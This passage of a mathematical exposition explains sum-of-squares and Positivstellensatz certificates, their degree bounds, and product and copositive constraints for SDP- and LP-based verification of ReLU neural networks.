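On the line y = 1 there is only one inequality, and it holds strictly at x = 3, so by the S-lemma constant multipliers can certify every quadratic bound that holds on this segment. Changing the description lowered the degree of the multipliers from two to zero, while the bound and the region stayed the same. The new inequality is the product of the two old ones. Adding such products to a description is a general technique, but it has drawbacks of its own.

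### Polynomial pieces

The result for the saturated segment is a special case of the Markov–Lukács theorem on polynomials in one variable. Let r be a polynomial that is nonnegative on the interval [l, u].

- If r has degree 2m, then r = σ₀ + (x − l)(u − x)σ₁, where σ₀ has degree at most 2m and σ₁ at most 2m − 2.
- If r has degree 2m + 1, then r = (x − l)σ₁ + (u − x)σ₂, where both multipliers have degree at most 2m.

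*Optimal degree bounds for sum-of-squares representations* (Taveira Blomenhofer, Gribling and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler form of the theorem. When the inequality 1 − x² ≥ 0 describes the interval from −1 to 1, the certificate's degree exceeds that of r by at most one. This bound holds whatever the margin, even for a polynomial that touches zero inside the interval.

The proof is short if one accepts a classical theorem of Fejér and Riesz about trigonometric polynomials. Zhao and Gan (2026), in *Sharp Degree Bounds for Putinar Certificates in Terms of the Positivity Margin*, argue this way, and a small change to their argument gives the low degrees above. Let r have degree at most 2m on the interval from −1 to 1, and put x = cos θ. By Fejér and Riesz, r(cos θ) = |Q(e^{iθ})|² for some polynomial Q of degree at most 2m with complex coefficients. Multiplying Q(e^{iθ}) by e^{−imθ} does not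 change its absolute value, and it turns the expression into V(cos θ) + sin θ · W(cos θ), where V has degree at most m and W at most m − 1. Replacing θ by −θ leaves r(cos θ) as it was but flips the sign of the sine. If we average the two formulas for r, the mixed terms cancel, and

r(x) = |V(x)|² + (1 − x²)|W(x)|².

Each absolute value squared is the square of a real part plus the square of an imaginary part, so both are SOS.

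We can now certify any valid quadratic bound on a piece y = p(x), where p is a polynomial of degree k and x runs from l to u. (A constant piece counts as k = 1.) We write the bound as q = ax² + by² + cxy + dx + ey + f.

1. Substitute y = p(x). The result, r(x) = q(x, p(x)), is a polynomial in x of degree at most 2k, and it is nonnegative on the interval because the bound is valid.
2. Apply the theorem to get r = σ₀ + (x − l)(u − x)σ₁, where σ₁ has degree at most 2k − 2. If r has odd degree, treat it as a polynomial of the next even degree.
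3. Restore y. The difference q(x, y) − r(x) equals (y − p(x))τ with τ = b(y + p(x)) + cx + e, so τ serves as the multiplier of the equation y − p(x) = 0.

On the saturated segment, the third step gives τ = −5(y + 1) + 6x, the multiplier found above. For any affine piece k is 1, so σ₁ is a constant. That covers every segment of ReLU and of saturation, provided that the description contains the quadratic inequality (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0. With the two linear inequalities instead, the multipliers have degree at most 2k, because

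(u − l)(x − l)(u − x) = (u − x)²(x − l) + (x − l)²(u − x).

A cubic piece needs a σ₁ of degree at most four.

When the pieces are polynomial and the multipliers have the degrees above, the method is complete, so an infeasible SDP proves that the bound is false, at least if the solver's arithmetic is exact. This is an exception to the rule in the previous section that an infeasible SDP does not refute a bound.

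### Putinar's theorem

A band around tanh is two-dimensional, and a region that involves several neurons has more dimensions still. The theorem of Markov and Lukács does not apply to them. The main guarantee that remains is one that Mihai Putinar proved in 1993. It concerns Archimedean descriptions, which are those for which the inequality

R − x₁² − … − xₙ² ≥ 0

has a certificate for some number R. If a description is Archimedean, every polynomial that is strictly positive on the region has a certificate of some degree.

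An Archimedean description always defines a bounded region. Baldi and Slot (2023), in *Degree Bounds for Putinar's Positivstellensatz on the Hypercube*, point out that the converse is false. For example, the inequalities

x − ½ ≥ 0,  y − ½ ≥ 0,  1 − xy ≥ 0

define a bounded region on which x² + y² never exceeds 4.25. Yet 5 − x² − y² ≥ 0 has no certificate of any degree, despite its margin of 0.75. Suppose it had one, with multipliers σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃, and look at the terms of highest degree on the right-hand side. If that degree is odd, these terms come from xσ₁ and yσ₂, which are both nonnegative when x and y are positive, so they cannot cancel. If it is even, they come from σ₀ and −xyσ₃, which are both nonnegative when x and y have opposite signs, so they cannot cancel either. The highest degree must therefore be two, as on the left. But at (1, −1) the quadratic terms on the right are nonnegative,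 and those on the left add up to −2. The same argument excludes every other R.

The remedy is to add R − x² − y² ≥ 0 to the description, which does not change the region if R is large enough. For neural networks this is rarely a problem, because bound propagation supplies an interval for every variable, and the intervals together imply such an inequality. The ReLU graph on the interval from −1 to 1 does not even need a limit on y:

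2 − x² − y² = 2(1 − x²) + (x − y)² + 2y(x − y).

The last term is a multiple of the equation y(x − y) = 0, so this is a certificate with constant multipliers. By Putinar's theorem, every quadratic bound with a positive margin on this graph has a certificate that covers both segments at once.

### Bounds without a margin

The theorem requires a positive margin, but people often want bounds that touch the relation, since those exclude the most. Some of these bounds still have certificates, such as the one on the saturated segment, which touches it at both ends. Others have none. In the previous section's example, the single point x = 0 described by −x² ≥ 0, the bound x + ε ≥ 0 has a certificate for every ε > 0, but x ≥ 0 has none. This does not contradict the S-lemma, which requires a point where the constraint is strictly positive, because −x² is never positive.

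When a bound q ≥ 0 is tight, one can instead certify q + ε ≥ 0 for some small ε, which is usually almost as useful in an argument about a network. In the example, however, the multiplier was 1/(4ε), and a higher degree would not make it smaller. At x = −2ε, the polynomial x + ε equals −ε and the constraint polynomial equals −4ε², so a multiplier of any degree must be at least 1/(4ε) there.

Here a small margin requires large coefficients while the degree stays at zero. In an example that Gilbert Stengle published in 1996, it requires a high degree. He described the interval from −1 to 1 by

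(1 − x²)³ ≥ 0

and considered the bound 1 − x² ≥ 0. With the usual description, 1 − x² ≥ 0, there is nothing to prove. With Stengle's description there is no certificate, and the loosened bound 1 − x² + ε ≥ 0 needs a degree that grows at least in proportion to 1/√ε.

Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues report an exact formula that Didier Henrion found in 2026. With certificates of degree at most 2k, the smallest possible ε is 1/(k(k − 2)), for k ≥ 3. At degree six that is 1/3, and the certificate is

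4/3 − x² = ⅓x²(3 − 2x²)² + (4/3)(1 − x²)³.

To reach ε = 0.01 one needs degree 24, and to reach ε = 0.0001 one needs degree 204.

The reason is that the multiplier σ₁ has to be small inside the interval and very large just outside it. Take ε = 0.01. At x² = ½ the left-hand side is 0.51 and the constraint polynomial is 0.125, so σ₁ is at most about 4. At x² = 1.02 the left-hand side is −0.01 and the constraint polynomial is −0.000008, so σ₁ is at least 1,250. Between these points, x increases only from about 0.71 to 1.01. If a polynomial of degree k is bounded on an interval, then near the ends of that interval it can change substantially only over distances of about 1/k² or more. A substantial change over a distance of ε therefore requires a degree of about 1/√ε.

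### How fast the degree grows in the worst case

Stengle's description is artificial, but a description that a program assembles from many constraints may have similar defects without anyone noticing. So mathematicians have looked for upper bounds on the degree that hold for every Archimedean description. They keep the description fixed, scale q to a fixed size and let the margin ε go to zero.

Jiawang Nie and Markus Schweighofer gave the first such limit in 2007. It is exponential in a power of 1/ε, which makes it useless even for moderate margins. In 2023, Lorenzo Baldi and Bernard Mourrain replaced it with a power of 1/ε whose exponent depends on the number of variables n and the Łojasiewicz exponent L. L measures how slightly points just outside the region can violate the constraints that describe it. It is the smallest L ≥ 1 such that, near the region, the distance to the region raised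 to the power L is at most a constant times the largest constraint violation. The ReLU description has L = 2. For example, the point (0, d) lies at height d above the ReLU graph, but it satisfies y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x and violates the equation y(x − y) = 0 only by d².

Baldi, Mourrain and Adam Parusiński then found an exponent that does not depend on n. In May 2026, Heijmans-Kuryatnikova, Vera and Zuluaga lowered it further in *Degree Bounds for Positivstellensätze of general semialgebraic sets*. They add one new variable for each constraint, which turns the region into a box, where better degree bounds were available, and then substitute the constraint polynomials back for the new variables.

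| Result | Limit on the degree, up to a constant factor | For the ReLU graph (n = 2, L = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and Schweighofer (2007) | exponential in a power of 1/ε | exponential in a power of 1/ε |
| Baldi and Mourrain (2023) | ε^(−2.5nL) | ε^(−10) |
| Baldi, Mourrain and Parusiński (2025) | ε^(−(7L + 3)) | ε^(−17) |
| Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues (May 2026) | ε^(−2L) | ε^(−4) |
| Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues; Zhao and Gan (October 2026) | ε^(−1/2) · log²(1/ε) | ε^(−1/2) · log²(1/ε) |

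The October results remove both n and L from the exponent, although the constant factor still depends on the description. They also cannot be improved in general, because both preprints contain an example that needs this degree. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues use the part of the unit ball in which all three coordinates are nonnegative. Its description is

x₁ ≥ 0,  x₂ ≥ 0,  x₁x₂x₃ + x₃⁵ ≥ 0,  1 − x₁² − x₂² − x₃² ≥ 0.

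The third polynomial equals x₃(x₁x₂ + x₃⁴), so together with the first two inequalities it forces x₃ ≥ 0. But certifying even the degree-one bound x₃ + ε ≥ 0 requires a degree that grows like ε^(−1/2) · log²(1/ε). If the description contained x₃ ≥ 0, the multiplier 1 would certify the bound with ε = 0.

In the preprint by Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues, the constant factor may depend on q as well as on the description. Zhao and Gan, also in a preprint, prove a uniform version. For a fixed description, a fixed Archimedean certificate for it and a fixed maximum degree of q, a single constant works for every q that stays between −1 and 1 on a certain box around the region. The uniform version is better suited to searching for quadratic bounds, because the coefficients of q are unknowns in the search.

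Zhao and Gan give a written proof, while Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues give only formal proofs in Lean. The latter group obtained their results over several months with extensive use of generative AI. They chose not to publish AI-written proofs because, in their view, such proofs neither help people understand the mathematics nor credit earlier work properly. They plan to write their own. Until then, a reader can check every deduction by computer but still has to confirm that the formal statements match the results in the preprint.

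### Where the square root and the logarithms come from

Zhao and Gan's proof explains the form of the limit. It uses Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on an interval and grow faster outside it than any other polynomial of the same degree with that bound. At a distance ε outside the interval, a Chebyshev polynomial of degree d has grown by a factor of at most about e^(cd√ε), for some constant c. A polynomial therefore needs a degree of about log K / √ε to grow by a factor K over that distance.

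In Stengle's example, the multiplier may already be of order 1/ε² just inside the interval, so K is a constant and no logarithm appears. Zhao and Gan construct another example with one inequality. They set u = 1 − x² − y², describe the unit disk by u(x⁴ + u⁴) ≥ 0, and certify u + ε ≥ 0. Here the multiplier must grow like a power of 1/ε, which contributes one factor of log(1/ε) to the degree. In their three-variable example, log K grows like log²(1/ε), so the degree has two logarithmic factors.

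Their upper limit uses the same mechanism in reverse. Let a be q minus half its margin, suitably scaled. The proof starts from an identity ap = 1 + r, where p and r are nonnegative on the region for algebraic reasons. This shows that a is positive on the region, but the factor p keeps the identity from being a certificate for q. To remove p, Zhao and Gan take a polynomial in one variable that is close to zero between 0 and 1 and at least 1 between −1 and −ε, and substitute a for the variable. A squared Chebyshev polynomial of degree about log(size of p) / √ε has this shape. The initial p contains products of inequalities, which a certificate does not allow, and replacing them can raise log(size of p) to the order of log²(1/ε).

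If the description contains at most two inequalities, a direct algebraic identity removes the products while keeping p as small as a power of 1/ε, and the limit improves to ε^(−1/2) · log(1/ε). Equations do not count towards the two, but an inequality that bounds the region does. Examples with one inequality, with two inequalities, and with a single equation and no inequality show that the remaining logarithm is necessary. The gain is modest, because log(1/ε) is about 9 at ε = 0.0001.

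### Well-behaved descriptions

A regularity condition on the description improves the rate much more. A description satisfies the linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) if, at every point of the region, the gradients of the constraints that hold with equality there are linearly independent. Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues show that for Archimedean descriptions satisfying LICQ, the degree grows no faster than ε^(−1/4), with no logarithmic factor. Cutting the margin by a factor of 10,000 then raises the bound on the degree by a factor of about 10, compared with more than 100 for the general bound.

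This also settles the case of a box described by 1 − xᵢ² ≥ 0 for each variable. Baldi and Slot showed in 2023 that the worst-case degree on the box lies between ε^(−1/8) and ε^(−1). Taveira Blomenhofer and colleagues show that it is ε^(−1/4), and that Baldi and Slot's example, (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²) + ε, needs this degree. That polynomial has degree four, so it does not show that quadratic bounds on a box can need multipliers of equally high degree.

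Stengle's description fails the condition because the gradient of (1 − x²)³ is zero at both ends of the interval. The description of the whole ReLU graph also fails it, at every point. Where y = x > 0, for instance, the inequality y − x ≥ 0 holds with equality and has gradient (−1, 1), while the equation y(x − y) = 0 has gradient (y, −y), which points in the opposite direction. At the origin, the equation's gradient is zero. A description of a network that contains this equation for each neuron therefore fails the condition too, so only the general limit applies to it. The separate segments satisfy the condition. On the active segment, y − x = 0 has gradient (−1, 1), and the inequality that limits x at either end has a gradient along the x-axis. Splitting the graph into segments thus improves the guarantee but requires more certificates.

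An engineer cannot use these results to choose a degree, because they are about worst cases and their constant factors are unknown and depend on the description. Zhao and Gan, for example, obtain part of their constant factors from a general theorem on the growth of semialgebraic functions, which gives no numerical value. In practice, one starts with low degrees and raises them until the SDP becomes feasible or too large to solve.

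### What a higher degree costs

The size of the SDP depends on the half-degree of σ₀, that is, on the highest degree of the monomials in its vector v₀. The number of these monomials is the side of the Gram matrix, and it grows quickly with the half-degree:

| Variables | Half-degree | Side of the Gram matrix | Free entries | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
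| 2 | 4 | 15 | 120 | 45 |
| 2 | 7 | 36 | 666 | 120 |
| 100 | 1 | 101 | 5,151 | 5,151 |
| 100 | 2 | 5,151 | 13,268,976 | 4,598,126 |

For a single neuron, the problem is small even at half-degree seven. If the piece is a polynomial curve y = p(x), substituting p(x) for y makes it smaller. A piece of degree seven leads to a σ₀ of degree 14, whose Gram matrix is 36 × 36 in two variables and 8 × 8 in x alone.

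For a fixed number of variables n, the side length of the matrix grows roughly like dⁿ. If the degree has to grow by a factor of 10 when the margin shrinks by a factor of 100, as in Stengle's example, the side length grows by a factor of about 100 with two variables and about a million with six.

With 100 variables, going from half-degree one to two is prohibitive unless one exploits sparsity. At half-degree two there are 4.6 million equations, and a standard interior-point solver often stores a square matrix with one row for each equation. That matrix has about 2 × 10¹³ entries and needs roughly 170 terabytes in double precision. By contrast, adding one more quadratic inequality with a constant multiplier introduces a single new unknown and keeps the Gram matrix at 101 × 101.

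## How the structure of the multipliers decides what can be certified

If higher degrees take too much computation, we can keep σ₀ quadratic and add more inequalities instead. We can get valid ones by multiplying pairs of inequalities already in the description, because a product of two nonnegative numbers is nonnegative. These products are especially useful for networks, since they can link two neurons that otherwise appear only in separate constraints.

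### Two copies of one neuron

Suppose a network computes the same neuron twice, so that y₁ and y₂ both equal ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. The difference y₁ − y₂ is always 0, and we want to prove an upper bound on it. Take the description

- y₁ ≥ 0,  y₁ − x ≥ 0,  y₁(y₁ − x) = 0
- y₂ ≥ 0,  y₂ − x ≥ 0,  y₂(y₂ − x) = 0
- 1 − x² ≥ 0

and constant multipliers. The best bound one can certify is then ½. A certificate for ½ comes from the identity

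½ − y₁ + y₂ = [(x + 1)/2 − y₁] + ½y₂ + ½(y₂ − x).

The bracket is the upper edge of the ReLU graph, which already has a certificate with constant multipliers. The other two terms are inequalities from the description with multiplier ½.

To show that no smaller bound has a certificate, let x be 1 and −1 equally often, and set y₁ = (x + 1)/2 and y₂ = 0. The second neuron is wrong at x = 1, where it should output 1, but the averages hide this:

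| Polynomial | At x = 1 | At x = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| y₁ − x | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| y₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ − x | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁(y₁ − x), y₂(y₂ − x), 1 − x² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₁ − y₂ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

Every inequality has a nonnegative average, and both equations average to zero. If c − (y₁ − y₂) has a certificate with constant multipliers, its average is also nonnegative, so c must be at least ½.

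### Products across neurons

Now add the products y₁(y₂ − x) ≥ 0 and y₂(y₁ − x) ≥ 0, which combine a constraint on one neuron with a constraint on the other. The first of them is −1 at the faulty point and 0 at the other, so its average is −½ and the counterexample no longer works. In fact the two products force the neurons to agree:

−(y₁ − y₂)² = y₁(y₂ − x) + y₂(y₁ − x) − y₁(y₁ − x) − y₂(y₂ − x).

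The first two terms on the right are the new products, and the last two are the ReLU equations with multiplier −1. Hence −(y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 0 on the region, which is possible only if y₁ = y₂. The identity that certified x + ε ≥ 0 from −x² ≥ 0 earlier, with y₂ − y₁ in place of x, then certifies the bound we wanted for every ε > 0:

ε − (y₁ − y₂) = (√ε − (y₁ − y₂)/(2√ε))² + (1/(4ε)) · (−(y₁ − y₂)²).

Every term still has degree two. The bound can now be any ε > 0 instead of ½, although the multipliers again grow like 1/(4ε). Putinar's theorem also guarantees a certificate for every ε > 0 without the products, but only at some unspecified higher degree.

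With separate preactivations x₁ and x₂, the same combination of products and equations equals

(y₁ − y₂)((x₁ − x₂) − (y₁ − y₂)).

This expression is nonnegative because the slope of ReLU between any two points lies between 0 and 1. The inequality is called the slope constraint. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave slope constraints out of their network descriptions because there is one for every pair of neurons. A network with 300 neurons has 44,850 pairs, and many of them link neurons in distant layers, which destroys the sparsity that their method exploits.

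Konrad Schmüdgen's theorem of 1991 uses products systematically. A Schmüdgen certificate has the form

q = Σ σ_J · ∏_{j∈J} gⱼ,

where J runs over all subsets of the m inequalities and every σ_J is SOS. The empty subset contributes σ₀. If the region is bounded, every polynomial that is strictly positive on it has such a certificate. Unlike Putinar's theorem, this needs no Archimedean description. The previous section gave a bounded region, with x ≥ ½, y ≥ ½ and xy ≤ 1, for which no certificate of any degree bounds x² + y². One product supplies what was missing:

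2 − x = 2(1 − xy) + 2(x − ½)(y − ½) + (y − ½).

This proves x ≤ 2, and exchanging x and y proves y ≤ 2.

With m inequalities, there are 2ᵐ products to consider, one for each subset. Ten ReLU neurons with two inequalities each have 1,048,576 products, and each product needs its own multiplier. Limiting the total degree removes most of them. At degree two, only the 190 products of two different inequalities remain, and their multipliers are single numbers. But 300 neurons already have 179,700 such products, so large networks require some way to choose among them.

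Products also improve some known worst-case guarantees. Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues prove that with products the required degree grows no faster than ε^(−L), where L is the Łojasiewicz exponent. Their limit without products has twice that exponent. The limit of October 2026 is better than both whenever the description is Archimedean, and it applies with or without products, since a certificate may leave products unused. The main reason to use products is therefore what they achieve at low degree, as in the example.

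### Certificates with a denominator

The exact bound y₁ − y₂ ≤ 0 has no Schmüdgen certificate of any degree. The polynomial y₂ − y₁ is zero everywhere on the graph, so each term of a certificate would have to be zero there as well. Consider the terms of degree one in x, y₁ and y₂:

- σ₀ is zero at the origin. It is a sum of squares of polynomials without a constant term, so it has no terms of degree one.
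- The inequality y₁ ≥ 0 is strict for x > 0, so its multiplier is zero there and, by continuity, at the origin. The product of the two again has no terms of degree one. The same reasoning covers the other single inequalities, with or without the factor 1 − x².
- The equations, and all products of two or more of the constraints y₁, y₂, y₁ − x and y₂ − x, have no terms below degree two.

The right-hand side thus has no terms of degree one, but y₂ − y₁ consists of nothing else.

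The Krivine–Stengle theorem, which Jean-Louis Krivine and Gilbert Stengle found independently in 1964 and 1974, covers such cases. It states that q ≥ 0 holds on the region if and only if

p · q = q²ᵏ + r

for some whole number k ≥ 0 and some p and r that are themselves sums of the form in Schmüdgen's theorem. The proof of soundness takes one line. If q were negative at a point of the region, the left-hand side would be at most zero there and the right-hand side positive. Since q equals (q²ᵏ + r)/p wherever p is not zero, p acts as a denominator. The factor (x² + y²)² that made Motzkin's polynomial a sum of squares has the same role.

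For the two neurons, q = y₂ − y₁, and we can take k = 1, p = 0 and r = −(y₁ − y₂)². The identity with the products is then a complete certificate for the exact bound.

This form needs neither a margin nor a bounded region, but it is awkward to compute with. Both p and r can contain all 2ᵐ products. Also, p multiplies q, so the equations are linear only if q is fixed. Finding the best bound therefore requires solving an SDP for each trial value of ε, whereas the other certificates allow ε to be an unknown. Newton and Papachristodoulou apply an equivalent version of the theorem to whole networks. This version certifies that a set is empty, so one proves a bound by adding its negation to the description and showing that no point remains.

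### All quadratic constraints on several ReLUs

The two products were enough for two identical neurons. For n ReLU neurons with arbitrary preactivations, *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives every valid quadratic constraint that is a quadratic form, meaning a quadratic in the xᵢ and yᵢ without linear or constant terms.

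Their argument treats each activation pattern separately. Let zᵢ = |xᵢ|. An active neuron has xᵢ = yᵢ = zᵢ, and an inactive one has xᵢ = −zᵢ and yᵢ = 0. Substituting these values turns the form into zᵀAz, where the symmetric matrix A depends on the pattern and z can be any vector with nonnegative entries. The constraint is therefore valid exactly when A is copositive for each of the 2ⁿ patterns, meaning that zᵀAz ≥ 0 for all such z.

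Copositivity is weaker than positive semidefiniteness because it requires the quadratic form to be nonnegative only on nonnegative vectors. The product y₁(y₂ − x₂) is an example. When the first neuron is active and the second is inactive, the product becomes z₁z₂, whose matrix has zeros on the diagonal and ½ elsewhere. This matrix has eigenvalues ½ and −½, so it is not positive semidefinite, but it is copositive because z₁z₂ is nonnegative for nonnegative z. In the other three activation patterns, the product is zero.

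For two or more neurons, the resulting set of constraints is as tight as quadratic forms allow. Only ReLU and its mirror image min(x, 0) satisfy every constraint. Changing the sign of every variable turns one function into the other but leaves any quadratic form unchanged, so no quadratic form can separate them, though linear constraints such as y ≥ 0 do.

Testing copositivity is co-NP-complete, so Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace it with a sufficient condition: A is copositive if A = S + N, where S is positive semidefinite and every entry of N is nonnegative. Both requirements fit into an SDP. In the certificate, S gives the squares, and the entries of N are nonnegative constant multipliers for the products zᵢzⱼ. Every copositive matrix up to size 4 × 4 has such a decomposition, but from 5 × 5 on some do not. This is again Hilbert's distinction between nonnegative and SOS polynomials.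 If we write zᵢ = uᵢ², then A is copositive when the resulting quartic in u is nonnegative, and A = S + N when this quartic is SOS.

The complete set is practical only for small n because it involves 2ⁿ patterns. A subset that takes less computation uses a single matrix for all patterns. It contains the ReLU equations with arbitrary multipliers and all forms wᵀQw, where Q is copositive and w lists the 2n nonnegative numbers yᵢ and yᵢ − xᵢ. This subset includes the products in the two-neuron example and the slope constraints. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that adding the slope constraints separately gains nothing.

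The subset takes less computation than the complete set but can certify less. In a feedback system with four ReLUs, where a factor α scales their influence on the rest of the system, the SDP with the subset becomes infeasible at α = 0.699, while the SDP with the complete set still proves stability at α = 1.1. Some of this difference may come from the relaxation, which is exact for the 4 × 4 matrices of the complete set but not for the 8 × 8 matrix Q. The complete set took only slightly longer, 22.1 seconds instead of 17.5 for twenty values of α, but it had just 16 patterns to check, and with twenty neurons there would be over a million.

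The same approach works for constraints on the difference between two evaluations of a network. These constraints bound the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. This case has 4ⁿ conditions. For a network with three ReLUs, the standard constraints gave a bound of 1.2528 and the relaxed complete set gave 1.1817. The largest stretch among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound cannot be improved at this precision.

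For larger networks, Khalife and colleagues divide the neurons into blocks and apply the less computationally demanding subset, with the relaxation S + N, to each block. With 300 neurons in one block, Q has 180,300 free entries, whereas thirty blocks of ten neurons have 6,300 in total. The division drops all products between blocks. If the two identical neurons of the example landed in different blocks, and nothing else linked them, the bound on their difference would return to ½. One of the grouping rules that Khalife and colleagues suggest would prevent this by putting neurons with similar incoming weights in the same block. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark for aircraft collision avoidance, the blocks tightened the output bounds but made the SDPs much slower to solve.

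### The exact limit

The averages at the start of this section gave a wrong answer because they came from a point the network cannot produce. Excluding all such points would make the bound exact. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (Brown, Schmerling and colleagues, 2022) shows which condition on the averages excludes them for a ReLU network with a bounded polyhedral input set and a linear bound on the output.

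Collect in a vector z the numbers yᵢ and yᵢ − xᵢ for every neuron, a nonnegative variable for the slack in each input inequality, and the constant 1. (The inputs themselves are also written as differences of nonnegative numbers.) The unknown is a matrix that contains the averages of all products of two entries of z. It has to satisfy three kinds of conditions:

1. Each linear equation of the network holds on average, and so does its square.
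2. The average of yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) is zero for each neuron.
3. The matrix is completely positive, meaning that it is a sum of matrices zzᵀ in which every z has nonnegative entries.

A quantity with average b whose square has average b² cannot vary, so the first condition makes each z satisfy the equation. The third condition makes every yᵢ(yᵢ − xᵢ) nonnegative, so if their average is zero, each of them is zero. Every z, suitably scaled, is then an evaluation of the network, and the optimum equals the true minimum of the output. The problem is linear except for the third condition, so all the difficulty comes from that condition.

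Completely positive matrices are dual to copositive ones. The usual relaxation of complete positivity, which is dual to S + N, requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. The vectors z in the decomposition may then have negative entries, as long as the averages are nonnegative. This relaxation rules out the misleading averages for the two neurons, since the entry for y₁(y₂ − x) would be −½. It also includes the products of all the inequalities automatically, because every inequality has its own slack variable in z.

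Brown and colleagues tested the relaxation on 100 random networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output, using an exact solver to find the true minimum for each. The relaxation was often exact, and its median error was orders of magnitude smaller than that of three earlier SDP methods. When they dropped the requirement of nonnegative entries, the relative error rose to between 243 and 51,000, which makes the bounds useless. The earlier methods also lack some of these conditions, but they were far more accurate because they also use limits on each neuron from bound propagation. The experiment shows how much accuracy the products contribute, but because the networks had only ten hidden neurons, it doesn't show whether the full relaxation is practical to compute for a large network.

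### Linear programs

Certificates also take less computation to find if we use only nonnegative constants, not squares, as the multipliers of products, whose factors may repeat. The search then becomes a linear program, and solvers handle much larger linear programs than SDPs. Heijmans-Kuryatnikova and colleagues use the name Krivine–Stengle for one such certificate, which is built from products of the gⱼ and 1 − gⱼ and has no denominator. They also prove the first explicit degree limits for linear programs on general bounded regions. For products of the gⱼ and 1 ± xᵢ, the degree grows no faster than ε^(−2L).

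Nonnegative combinations of products of the inequalities cannot certify a bound that touches zero at a point where all the inequalities are strict. Take x² ≥ 0 on the interval from −1 to 1, described by 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0. Every product of these two is positive at x = 0, so a combination that is zero there must have all its multipliers equal to zero, and it cannot equal x². The loosened bound x² + ε ≥ 0 does have a certificate, but for odd degree N the smallest possible ε is 1/N, so ε = 0.01 requires degree 101. If squares are allowed, x² is its own certificate for the exact bound, with degree two and no search required.

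In the two-neuron example, the original description gives a linear program no upper bound at all at degree two, because y₁ on its own never appears with a negative coefficient in the available inequalities and products. If we add the limits 1 − x, 1 + x, 1 − y₁ and 1 − y₂, there are eight linear inequalities with 36 products of two factors, and a certificate for ½ exists:

½ − y₁ + y₂ = ½(1 − y₁)² + ½y₁² + (1 − y₁)y₂ + y₁(y₂ − x) − y₁(y₁ − x).

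Here the two squares count as products of an inequality with itself. No bound below ½ is possible, even with all the products across neurons available. Let L assign ½ to y₁ and 0 to x, to y₂ and to every monomial of degree two. All 36 products have nonnegative values under L. But L cannot be a real average, since y₁ would have mean ½ and mean square 0. Requiring the moment matrix to be positive semidefinite rules L out, but a linear program does not impose this condition.

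### Diagonally dominant Gram matrices

Amir Ali Ahmadi and Anirudha Majumdar proposed a compromise that keeps some squares. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix is positive semidefinite, and the condition consists of linear inequalities, so requiring the Gram matrices to be diagonally dominant again leads to a linear program. The resulting polynomials are nonnegative combinations of squares of single monomials and of sums or differences of two monomials. A scaled version allows any squares of the form (a·mᵢ + b·mⱼ)², where mᵢ and mⱼ are monomials, but leads to a somewhat harder convex problem. According to Brown and colleagues, Dvijotham and colleagues used diagonally dominant matrices in 2020 to verify networks by linear programming.

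The restriction excludes squares that need three monomials. With constant multipliers, the certificate for the upper edge of ReLU requires σ₀ = ¼(x + 1 − 2y)², which is not a sum of squares with two monomials each, so neither version can certify this edge with the same description and constant multipliers.

For the two neurons, with the original description and all products across neurons, the best bound is 1:

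1 − y₁ + y₂ = ½(1 − y₁)² + ½(y₁ − x)² − y₁(y₁ − x) + ½(1 − x²) + y₂.

This bound is no better than the one that follows from y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≥ 0. To see that no smaller bound can be certified, let L assign 1 to y₁ and to every monomial of degree two, and 0 to x and y₂. Then L is nonnegative on all the constraints and on all squares of polynomials with two monomials, but L(y₁ − y₂) = 1. L is −1 on (1 − y₁ + y₂)², which the restriction excludes because the polynomial being squared has three monomials.

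A change of variables can fix this. If d = y₁ − y₂ is one of the variables, the square (√ε − d/(2√ε))² has only two terms, and the scaled version certifies every ε > 0. Diagonal dominance, unlike positive semidefiniteness, depends on the choice of variables, so a certificate that is easy to compute may exist only in coordinates that one has to guess.

| Certificate of total degree two | Upper bounds on y₁ − y₂ it can prove |
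|---|---|
| Each neuron's own constraints, σ₀ SOS | ½ and above |
| Products across neurons added, σ₀ SOS | every ε > 0 |
| Nonnegative constants on products, with limits on x, y₁ and y₂ | ½ and above |
| Products across neurons added, Gram matrix of σ₀ diagonally dominant | 1 and above |

### Smaller monomial bases

A Gram matrix has one row for each monomial in its vector v, and many of these monomials are often unnecessary. The Newton polytope of a polynomial p is the convex hull of the exponent vectors of its monomials. Bruce Reznick showed in 1978 that if p is SOS, every monomial in the polynomials being squared has its exponent vector in this polytope scaled by one half, so v can omit all other monomials without losing any certificate.

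The shrunken polytope often still contains more monomials than the decomposition needs. *Neural Sum-of-Squares* by Pelleriti, Spiegel and colleagues (2025) gives the example 4x⁴ + 12x²y² + 9y⁴ + 1 = (2x² + 3y²)² + 1. There are six monomials up to degree two. The Newton polytope with a further consistency check reduces them to 1, x², y² and xy, but the first three are enough. Nobody knows how hard it is to find the smallest basis in general, so Pelleriti and colleagues train a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict a small one.

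To obtain training data, they work backwards. They choose a set of monomials and a random positive semidefinite matrix, and multiply out to get a polynomial whose basis they already know. This gave them over 100 million examples. For a new polynomial, the method has four steps:

1. The transformer lists the monomials it predicts.
2. A repair step adds monomials until every term of the polynomial is a product of two monomials in the basis. This is necessary for a certificate but not sufficient.
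3. A solver tries the SDP with this basis.
4. If the SDP is infeasible, the method enlarges the basis and tries again, until it has used every monomial in the shrunken Newton polytope.

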